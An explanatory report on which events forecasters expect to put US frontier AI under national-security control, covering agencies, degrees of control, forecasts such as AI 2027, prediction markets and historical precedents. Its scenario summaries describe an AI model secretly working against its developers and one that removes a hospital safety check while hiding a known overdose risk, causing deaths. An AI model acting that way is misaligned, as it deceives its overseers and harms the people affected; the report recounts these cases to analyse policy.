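# Triggers that forecasts name for national-security control of frontier AI

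## What national-security control of AI means, and how an event could bring it about

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. In the United States, these companies are private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and until recently they decided almost alone how to test and guard their models and when to release them. Many forecasters expect defense or intelligence agencies to take over these decisions after a trigger, which is an event or finding such as a foreign theft, a deadly accident, or a model that can break into well-defended networks. This would be national-security control, which does not require government ownership.

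A model is "frontier" if it matches or exceeds the best of its day, as the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes, so the models that qualify change with each generation. Officials would most want to guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards.

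### The agencies, and why it matters which one leads

Five American government bodies come up repeatedly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department, tests AI models and is the industry's main point of contact in government. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Defense Department itself, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI systems and uses them in military work. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear arsenal. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities defend theirs.

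A civilian tester can work in the open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) offers the comparison of the federal auto-safety regulator, which crashes cars, shares the data with the public and uses it to set standards. An intelligence agency normally classifies what it finds, so outside scientists cannot check the findings and voters do not hear of them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, warns that treating access to frontier AI as a security question may also draw effort away from routine measures, such as basic authentication, that would stop many attacks. The difference in openness between civilian testers and intelligence agencies has narrowed, though, because CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026. By August, Congress was asking why.

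Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), drawing on work by the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, describes a policy monopoly as a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and which institutions handle it. Policy stays the same while the monopoly lasts and can change quickly when it breaks. The forecasts amount to a claim that some trigger will stop people from defining AI as a commercial product and put national-security institutions in charge of it.

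By late 2026 no one body held that position. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). Its members include both the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, describes the job as leading broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions, which is unusual work for an intelligence director. A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. (The administration had by then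 renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Testing was thus moving out of the Commerce Department toward the president's own staff rather than the Pentagon, which shows that civilian agencies can lose control of AI without the security agencies gaining it.

### From testing access to ownership

Control comes in degrees. Most of what forecasters have in mind falls somewhere on this scale, which runs from the weakest form to the strongest:

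1. Access for testing. Government experts examine a model, and the company decides what to do about the results. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The NSA wants more: its deputy director spoke of access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August.

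2. Secret thresholds. Officials draw a line that triggers special treatment and keep its location classified. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, the NSA director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves officials to judge how much of their assessments to share with developers. A company may not know how near its next model is to the line.

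3. Conditions on release. The government influences when a model comes out, who gets it first and with what safeguards. On paper the June order made this voluntary. Later that month OpenAI held its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July, the Center for American Progress recounts, the administration cleared a broad launch.

4. Security staff and clearances inside companies. Guards and vetted employees surround the weights, and the government gains a say in who may work on them. A mild and voluntary relative of this exists. In a memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring summarizes it.

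5. Joint management. Officials and executives decide together which models to train, how to divide the computing power and which customers come first. NSPM-11 contains a narrow version for systems in military use. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must make sure that no one, commercial suppliers included, can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval.

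6. Ownership. The state holds the company, or at least the weights and the computers that run them.

A government need not move up this scale in order. The clearest American case so far is at the third level, and it came before much of the fourth was in place. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which "went dark worldwide" for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government owned no part of either model. The case also falls strictly short of national-security control, because Commerce is a civilian department, but it shows how much power over a model's release can be justified on security grounds.

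The case also shows why ownership is a poor measure of control. Control is the power to decide particular questions, and a government can have it over some questions and not others without holding legal title to a company's shares, assets or profits. Officials who care about hacking tools, weapons and keeping technology from China can seek the final say on those matters and let the company sell office software as it likes. This spares them from buying the company, running it, or fighting its shareholders in court. Some forecasters therefore expect soft nationalization, in which control grows through contracts, rules and personnel while the companies stay private. Others reply that these burdens would deter only a government that sees AI as one technology among many, and that a president who thought AI would decide the balance of world power would overcome them. The two camps disagree less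 than they seem to about what officials would end up deciding. Much confusion comes from forecasts that predict a "takeover" without specifying the level of control.

### Five steps from an event to control

For any trigger to lead to control, the same five steps must occur: an event happens, someone detects it, officials interpret it as a security matter, they decide to act, and they use a legal or informal instrument that changes what a company may do. The process can stop at any step.

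At the first step, the triggering event may not happen. For example, nobody steals the weights, or models level off below the ability that would have caused alarm. Companies have some influence over this, since a company that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before release removes a trigger that the government may never hear of.

Detection depends on who examines the models. A developer sees its own models first, and in a voluntary system it can keep quiet about what it finds. CAISI, the civilian tester, is weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. ABC News reports that one director lasted only days in April 2026 and the next resigned within months, with no permanent successor by November. The NSA is far better equipped, but like CAISI, it relies on companies to come forward, and its deputy director did not say which ones had.

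In the third step, officials interpret the event, and they can usually do so in several ways. Suppose criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network. Officials can treat the break-in as a crime, and in the June order Trump told the attorney general to give such cases priority. They can also treat it as the result of a software flaw, which CISA and the software's maker can patch. The defense and intelligence agencies have a strong claim to lead only if officials see a danger to the state.

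People who agree about the danger may still decide to do nothing, or to do less. Trump was due to sign a stronger version of the June order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump signed a scaled-back text twelve days later. If the report is right, one adviser's objection was enough to change the outcome without any change in the AI models.

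The last obstacle is the lack of a usable legal tool. Contributors to the legal forum Just Security argue that a mandatory permit system for AI models would need an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without one. This seems right about a general permit system, but the need for a statute is a weaker protection against a single order under an old law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) points out that the White House had not previously considered using export controls for this purpose, and that the industry could not reasonably have expected them. Cato also complains that a process based on informal requests and implied threats leaves a company little to dispute. If a company complies after a phone call, it has no order to challenge in court.

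Going through the steps once also changes how they work the next time. Once the NSA has a classified test, it is more likely to detect the next dangerous model, and officials who have used export controls know they can use them again.

### Why some events change policy and many do not

Political scientists have studied the middle of this sequence for forty years, mostly in connection with disasters. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book about how issues reach the US government's agenda. It means a crisis or disaster that gives a problem the push it needs. As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains, Kingdon pictured three streams that run more or less independently: problems, which compete for attention; policies, which are solutions somebody has already worked out; and politics, which includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and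 what officials believe the public mood to be. When the three meet, a window of opportunity opens, and people who already have a favored solution try to push it through.

Kingdon's definition was loose, since it also included powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition in *After Disaster* and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that harms a definable place or community or reveals the possibility of such harm. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. The event is "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention it will draw or what will come of it.

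Major events only sometimes change policy. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11 changed aviation security around the world. School shootings in the United States draw attention just as quickly but seldom change the law, partly because the opposing sides promote many competing accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to create opportunities for policy change, which required experience accumulated over several events. Events have more effect when they are severe, when people can plausibly call them unforeseeable, and when the framing of the problem points to a particular remedy. Their effect also depends on the agencies and laws already in place.

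For AI, this implies that a forecaster has to identify the event, the solution that is already prepared, and whether the people in power want that solution. If model weights are stolen, an order the Pentagon has already drafted may be a better guide to what follows than the size of the theft.

These ideas have limits when applied to AI. Kingdon built his theory from interviews about health care and transportation, where Congress and the press are central. Many AI triggers would fail Birkland's test that the public and policymakers learn of an event at the same time, because a company or an intelligence agency would learn of them first and might tell nobody. A secret finding can still lead to control, but a handful of officials would be acting without public alarm to push them or hold them to account.

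### Capability triggers and event triggers

The forecasts mix two kinds of trigger. A capability trigger is a model reaching a measured level of ability, for instance at finding software flaws or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. An event trigger is an occurrence at a particular time, such as a theft or an accident.

Capability triggers and accidents come to officials' attention in different ways. Abilities grow from one model to the next, and evaluators can track them, so a capability trigger resembles what Kingdon called an indicator, a statistic like the unemployment rate that shows a problem getting worse. Somebody also has to choose the test and the passing mark, so officials can bring the trigger forward or delay it by changing the mark. An accident happens at a definite time, regardless of what anyone has decided to measure. It is harder to predict, and harder to ignore if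 it happens in public.

The boundary between sudden events and gradual change is not sharp. DeLeo and colleagues found that indicators that accumulate quickly can put an issue on the agenda much as a sudden disaster does, as in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. An announcement can have the same effect. The cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model presumably developed gradually, but officials in Washington learned of them through a company statement in April 2026, and the executive order followed within two months. Fast progress makes such surprises more common because each new model differs more from the last one officials had absorbed.

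### Triggers, causes and pretexts

A trigger helps determine when control arrives, while underlying causes, such as rivalry with China or the growing military value of AI, determine whether it was likely to arrive at all. One can separate them by asking what would have happened without the trigger. If the same measure would have come a few months later on some other occasion, the event explains little beyond the timing. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference paper that revises some of the earlier theory, takes a similar view. It argues that events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. Large events also become symbols, which the contending parties interpret to suit their aims.

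That lets officials use an event as a pretext for something they wanted for other reasons. The export controls on Anthropic drew this charge immediately. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that officials were continuing a feud over Anthropic's limits on military use and were not seriously frightened by the model. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, recounts the same feud but allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

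An old quarrel between officials and a company is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that their stated fear was false, because officials can dislike a company and also be alarmed by its product. Their behavior would be better evidence: whether they wanted the measure before the event, whether it fits the danger they describe, whether they treat a rival's equally capable model the same way, and whether they lift the measure once the company has dealt with the problem. Judging the last two requires access to test results and thresholds, which are largely secret in the American system of 2026.

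## The forecasts and the triggers they name

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a government takeover of advanced AI to a wide audience. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argued that no startup can handle superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that the national security state will step in as the race to build it intensifies.

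Aschenbrenner's forecast has a date but no single trigger, since many events could make officials recognize what is coming. He comes closest to naming one when he writes about espionage. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he warned that the United States would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest, and that the security establishment would regret this more than anything else in the decade. He pictures the last stage of the work inside a SCIF, a secure room for classified material, which suggests that security agencies would run the research. But he leaves the form of control open, and "some form" of project could mean anything from a large contract to a state laboratory.

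The consultancy Gladstone AI centered its argument on espionage. After a year's work, it judged in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, and that the stakes were too high to let this continue. By then, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a national project, a "Manhattan Project for AGI".

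Gladstone's argument makes more sense as a case for acting immediately than as a forecast of when the government will act. If Chinese spies were already inside the labs in 2025, the condition that was supposed to make the government intervene was already present, and the government had not done so. For it to intervene, officials would also have to believe the claim, or a theft would have to become too obvious to ignore.

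Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, reject the Manhattan Project comparison as unrealistic. The AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and it affects the whole economy, which nuclear research did not. They expect control to increase gradually, as better models raise new national security concerns and each concern prompts another government measure. On this view, no single trigger or date marks the start of control. They thought the process was already under way in 2024.

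Gradual control is easier to predict correctly than a takeover by 2028, because the prediction has no deadline or stated end point and almost any new rule can count as confirmation. A fair test would require its supporters to name which decisions the government will control by a given year.

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, makes the case for informal control, which requires even less formal process. A company that relies on the government for contracts, permits and protection from foreign spies has good reason to agree to officials' requests. A fairly small trigger could then be enough, because nobody has to win a vote or a lawsuit. Such control leaves few traces, so it would be hard for a forecaster to establish that it had happened.

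### The chain of events in AI 2027

These forecasts give little detail about what happens between a trigger and control. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes that interval month by month. Its scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose American rivals trail it by three to nine months and whose Chinese competitor is DeepCent.

AI 2027 measures the pace of events with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding computing power, which AI does not speed up at this stage, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5 times faster. The multiplier describes only relative speed, so research that would have hit diminishing returns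 after some years of human effort still hits the same limits, but sooner.

Until the end of 2026, the government is mainly a customer. The Defense Department begins to contract directly with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but its procurement process slows it down. The multiplier rises from 1.5 early that year to about 2.

In February 2027, with the multiplier at 3, OpenBrain shows its new model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI testers. It volunteers this because only the executive branch could stop the company, and it might find out anyway. The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Somebody raises nationalization, and a staffer drafts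 a memo with options from business as usual to a full takeover. The president's advisers from the tech industry reply that nationalization would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. The president sets nationalization aside and adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

The requirements come too late to stop China from stealing the weights that same month, using an insider's credentials to copy the model in fragments from about 25 servers in under two hours. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. Military and intelligence personnel then join OpenBrain's security team, the first time in the story that government staff work inside the company. The president agrees to this within weeks of turning down a stronger measure.

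By May the multiplier is between its March level of 4 and its June level of 10. Officials consider the weights secure but worry about algorithmic secrets, many of which an employee could pass on in conversation. The defense contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. One spy still gets through, while some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions or their influence. The company can spare them because AI does so much of the work.

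In August the multiplier reaches 25, and the speed of research itself becomes the trigger. Officials could think of the AI as a good personal assistant when the multiplier was 2 or 3, but now they can see that AI dominates the research, and they begin to ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenseless or undermine nuclear deterrence. They order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further and wiretap its employees, which exposes the last spy. They also draw up contingency plans. One would use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to take the data centers of the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

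In September the multiplier reaches about 50 with Agent-4, which is secretly working against its developers. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this and write a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, through which company leaders and government officials jointly manage the company. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

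*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the more hopeful one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and in November the president finally uses the Defense Production Act. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five leading rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's replacement model has a multiplier of only 20, because the developers gave up some capability in exchange for readable reasoning. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. *AI 2027* calls this a form of soft nationalization.

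The government gains almost all of its control by contract. The Pentagon starts as a customer, and the contract gains a clause after each alarm until it includes a management committee. This avoids the legal obstacle that would stop many takeovers, but only because the scenario assumes that the company cooperates. The scenario makes this assumption explicit for the final step, the consolidation. That step is legally possible because the rival companies' leaders do not sue and accept token payments in return for seats in the merged project. If a company refused, the government would have to find out how far the Defense Production Act reaches.

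Many alarming findings also fail to bring about government control. The hacking demonstration leads only to a memo that has no effect. In July, outside testers retrain a smaller public model on biological weapons data and find that it gives amateurs dangerously good instructions. The government thinks terrorists who obtained the model's weights might be able to destroy civilization, but no new controls follow, apparently because the model resists jailbreaks and its weights stay on OpenBrain's servers. The government responds instead to a theft, the speed of research and a press scandal. The scandal mostly affects the timing, since some form of joint management was probably coming anyway. The White House was nervous about AI and about OpenBrain's power before the leak, and it had been making plans since August.

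### How the authors have revised their dates

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but they did not claim to know that all this would happen then, and their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a system that matches the best human programmer at a company but is faster and cheaper, was 2030. He said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. *AI 2027* also warns that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than it describes.

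Since then their dates have moved later and then earlier. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. A few months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which they run, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the summer the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates slightly and judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

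In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and the Oversight Committee follows seven months later. As a rough estimate, the same interval would put joint management in early 2028 if an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and in early 2029 if it arrives in mid-2028. These dates are probably a little early, because the automated coder is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder and the group's newer model predicts a somewhat slower takeoff than its earlier version did.

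The group's dates are now forecasts of what AI will be able to do if it advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments. How governments will respond is a separate guess, and the record on that is mixed so far. The scenario had China begin to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, which the group acknowledges does not seem to have happened. It also had OpenBrain's security by then good enough to keep out major criminal groups and disloyal insiders. The group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. If that is right, the theft at the center of the scenario has become easier to imagine, although the Chinese state effort behind it has not appeared.

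### Deaths in a hospital, and a plan for agreement

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with three American companies close together instead of one far ahead. It keeps the original timeline so that readers can compare the two. As in the original, China steals Agent-2. Military and intelligence staff join the security teams of all three companies, and an AI then kills people in May or June 2027.

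In one forecast, a hospital network asks a model called Neuro-2 to update the software for its automated medication dispensers. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely triggered safety check. Weeks later, extra doses get through during a busy period and four intensive-care patients die. The developer reviews the model's recorded reasoning and finds that it had identified the risk of overdose and did not tell the engineers. Protests break out in several states, where people are already angry about unemployment. The White House assigns more federal staff to oversee the AI companies. Congress passes a law requiring the companies to give the Energy Department the weights of their frontier models for national security evaluations, and providing $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

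Four deaths would not normally give a nuclear weapons agency access to an industry's most valuable secrets, but two details make this more believable. The model knew about the danger, so the deaths look less like a software fault and more like evidence of what such systems will do. Congress had also debated the bill at length, so a remedy was ready. The scenario may overstate how well that remedy fits. A hospital accident could just as easily lead to lawsuits or rules on medical software, and the scenario explicitly assumes a somewhat more competent government than the one in *AI 2027*.

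After a leaked memo in October, the president orders the two leading models to test each other for hidden aims, with the Energy Department in charge. Because of the results, he has OpenBrain shut down Agent-4. In November, American intelligence learns that DeepCent has overtaken the United States. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to a competitor, Elaris Labs, and sets up an Oversight Committee for decisions important to national security. OpenBrain gains from the same law in the earlier scenario but loses here because the government has come to distrust its models. Leading the race therefore does not guarantee that the government will build a company up.

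The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes the turning point in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, as AI research accelerates sharply, American officials realize that they have no control over the situation while the race continues. The plan's central element is a joint regulatory regime with China. In *AI 2027*, a similar fear leads the government to concentrate computing power in one national champion. The same trigger can therefore produce either a treaty or a security project, depending on whether leaders think the other side would keep an agreement.

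### Evidence from wargames and experts

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical research. In such exercises, participants play presidents, company leaders and foreign governments and decide what to do as events unfold. The authors say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are when discussing the subject.

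The exercises are weak evidence about how likely a government takeover is. The published scenario is a single storyline that the authors found plausible, so readers cannot tell from it how often or when the players chose nationalization. The players also presumably started from the authors' assumptions about how fast AI would improve. A game that begins with an intelligence explosion can show what people might do during one, but it is not evidence that one will happen. Players also do not answer to shareholders or courts, so they can seize a company with few consequences.

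*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how the government could use the Defense Production Act to centralize AI development, and notes that experts disagree about how likely centralization is. The paper is mainly about how to run a centralized project safely. It recommends risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, and a board of technical experts with power from Congress to block the training of new models.

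### What prediction markets count as control

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy. In late 2025, 82 forecasters there gave a 20% chance that the government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Aschenbrenner was much more confident in his prediction of a government project by 2028. The Metaculus forecast predates everything the government did about AI in 2026.

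Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a similar question with a later deadline. It pays out if the government "has taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before January 1, 2030. The website PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a price implying a 37% probability on March 18, 2026, and another tracker, Octagon AI, recorded 40% in early June. These prices deserve little weight because so few people traded. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts, each paying one dollar, so the total at stake was a few hundred dollars at most. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, and Octagon AI found no reason for the swing.

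The extra year does not account for the gap between the two sites. If the risk is constant over time, the Metaculus figure implies about 7% a year and the Kalshi figure about 13%. At the Metaculus rate, the chance over Kalshi's period would be about 23%, compared with Kalshi's 40%. The difference may come partly from the wording, the news between the two forecasts, and who took part.

A market on Manifold, where people bet play money, covered two kinds of control at the same time and with the same deadline, so the difference between the forecasts reflects the definition of control. Mantic's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, a September 2025 copy of that market, shows a 78% chance of "soft nationalization" of at least one frontier AI company by January 1, 2030, and a 47% chance of "hard nationalization". Among the named companies, xAI had the highest figures, at 56% and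 30%, and Google DeepMind the lowest, at 39% and 19%.

Hard nationalization means either that the federal government acquires majority ownership and voting rights, or that it exercises comprehensive control. The second route requires most of a list of conditions such as these:

- all staff become federal employees with security clearances;
- the government appoints the executives or must approve them;
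- all the company's research is classified and government-owned;
- the government is the only legal distributor of its products.

Soft nationalization requires much less. Under the market's rules, a company is softly nationalized if it meets at least one condition in any two of three categories of government power (management, operations and finance). The management conditions include having permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority inside the company, or government appointees in two or more voting board seats. The operations category is met if researchers on certain capabilities must have clearances, if large training runs need a federal license, or if the company must follow cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry's standard ones. The finance conditions include the government owning more than 25% of the voting shares or holding special shares with a veto. A company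 could therefore qualify because it has government liaisons and must follow stricter cybersecurity rules, even if its executives still decide what to build and sell.

These definitions could give three different answers on the same date when applied to the events of *AI 2027*. By May 2027, OpenBrain has compulsory clearances, which satisfy the operations category, and military and intelligence staff on its security team. If those staff count as liaisons with broad authority, soft nationalization has already happened. If they are only guards, it happens in October, when officials join the management committee. Kalshi's "operational control" might also begin in October, although a trader could object that a shared committee is not government control. The case for operational control becomes much stronger in November, when the president shuts down five companies' AGI projects. Hard nationalization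 has not happened even then, because the government does not own a majority of OpenBrain and shares its management with executives.

Ownership can also be mistaken for control. Kalshi has separate rules for contracts on whether the government takes a "stake" in a company. Under those rules, a stake includes shares, holdings through an investment vehicle that the government wholly controls, and rights that convert into shares. Announcing such a purchase can be enough for a contract to resolve yes. If the government bought 5% of an AI company and left its managers alone, the stake contract would resolve yes, but the purchase would not count toward a question about operational control.

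Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap between forecasts. Coinrithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* listed another Manifold market at 65% in June 2026, with 39 forecasters. Nationalization is normally a stricter condition than control, so its probability should be lower for the same period. Yet this figure is more than three times the one on Metaculus. The deadline is about two years later, but that is unlikely to account for the full difference, much of which probably comes from small groups of people betting play money. Anyone who quotes one of these percentages should also give the wording, the deadline and the site.

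### Which triggers recur

The table lists the main forecasts and the triggers they rely on most. A dash means that the trigger plays little part in that forecast.

| Forecast | Hacking ability | Theft or espionage | AI research speeds up or superintelligence nears | China catches up or leads | Fatal accident | Signs that a model works against its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | – | Adds urgency | Government project by 2027 or 2028 | Race draws in the security state | – | – |
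| *America's Superintelligence Project* | – | Main case for a national project | Raises the stakes | – | – | – |
| *Soft Nationalization* | – | – | Growing capability leads to one measure after another | – | – | – |
| *AI 2027* | Memo set aside; stricter contract | Military and intelligence staff in the company | Wiretaps and plans to seize computing power | Computing power merged, in one ending | – | Joint Oversight Committee, after a leak |
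| AI Futures Project, scenario with three rival companies | – | Military and intelligence staff in three companies | – | Computing power sold to a rival; Oversight Committee | Energy Department gets model weights | President orders a model shut down |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | – | – | Agreement with China | – | – | – |

Espionage and the approach of superintelligence are the triggers that forecasts name most often. In these forecasts, theft usually leads to guards, clearances and background checks. Larger changes, such as merging companies or putting officials in charge of research, come when leaders believe that superintelligence is near or that China is about to reach it first.

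Only one of these forecasts makes a fatal accident a main trigger. In *AI 2027*, help with biological weapons gets a dramatic scene but does not change who controls the company. No forecast's main trigger is a dispute over how the military may use a model. Hacking ability also plays a surprisingly small part. In *AI 2027* it leads only to a rejected memo and a stricter contract, whereas the real executive order of June 2026 made it the test for which models get special treatment.

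Agreement among these six forecasts is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the people behind them read one another and share a belief that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. Three of the six come from one organization, whose best-known author used to work at OpenAI, as Aschenbrenner did. Gladstone's forecast says the idea of a national project reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays. Readers who doubt that superintelligence could come so soon have little reason to be persuaded by how often the forecasts name it as a trigger. The case for espionage as a trigger is stronger, since model weights can be worth stealing long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

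## Events that put earlier technologies under military or civilian control

People who expect a government AI project often point to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. It is one of several cases in which an American agency gained control of a technology after some event. The military did not always get that control, and sometimes lost it later. In the table below, control can mean running a technology, classifying research on it or deciding who may buy it.

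| Technology | Triggering event or finding | Time until control changed | Who gained control | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | US enters World War I, April 1917 | 1 day | Navy | Almost 3 years |
| Nuclear fission, wartime | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | 3 years | Army | Over 4 years |
| Nuclear fission, peacetime | Hiroshima, August 1945 | 17 months | Atomic Energy Commission (civilian) | 28 years |
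| Spaceflight | Sputnik, October 1957 | 4 months for ARPA, 12 for NASA | ARPA (military) and NASA (civilian) | Both still exist |
| Gas centrifuges | Contractor's study, February 1960 | 8 to 12 months | Atomic Energy Commission and allied governments, through secrecy | Still in force in 2015 |
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar meeting, February 1975 | 16 months | National Institutes of Health (civilian) | Still in force, much relaxed |
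| Cryptography | Academic breakthroughs, 1976–77 | No full transfer | NSA, in part | Mostly gone by 2000 |
| Commercial satellites | Press reports of leaks to China, April 1998 | 6 months to a law, 11 to its effect | State Department, as arms exports | Over 15 years |
| Airport screening | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 10 weeks to a law, 14 months to full staffing | Transportation Security Administration (civilian) | Still in force |

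### The Army takes over nuclear fission

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt replied on October 19 that he had set up a committee of civilian and military representatives to study uranium, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein Letter*. The committee's first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940.

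Control then moved away from the military. In June 1940 the science administrator Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt, in under ten minutes, to create a National Defense Research Committee. Bush placed the uranium committee under it and removed the military members. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that he also barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped the publication of uranium research, two years before the Army took control.

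The turning point was a technical finding by a British group, the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 it reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion. It said existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. An American review in November was less sure, estimating that a bomb would need between two and 100 kilograms, but agreed that it would work. A month later, the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war and removed the limits on funding.

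In May 1942 the leaders of the atomic bomb project could not tell which of four production methods was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. This required factories, which the Army Corps of Engineers knew how to build, and an armed service could keep the work secret. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and in September put Leslie Groves, who had been overseeing construction of the Pentagon, in charge.

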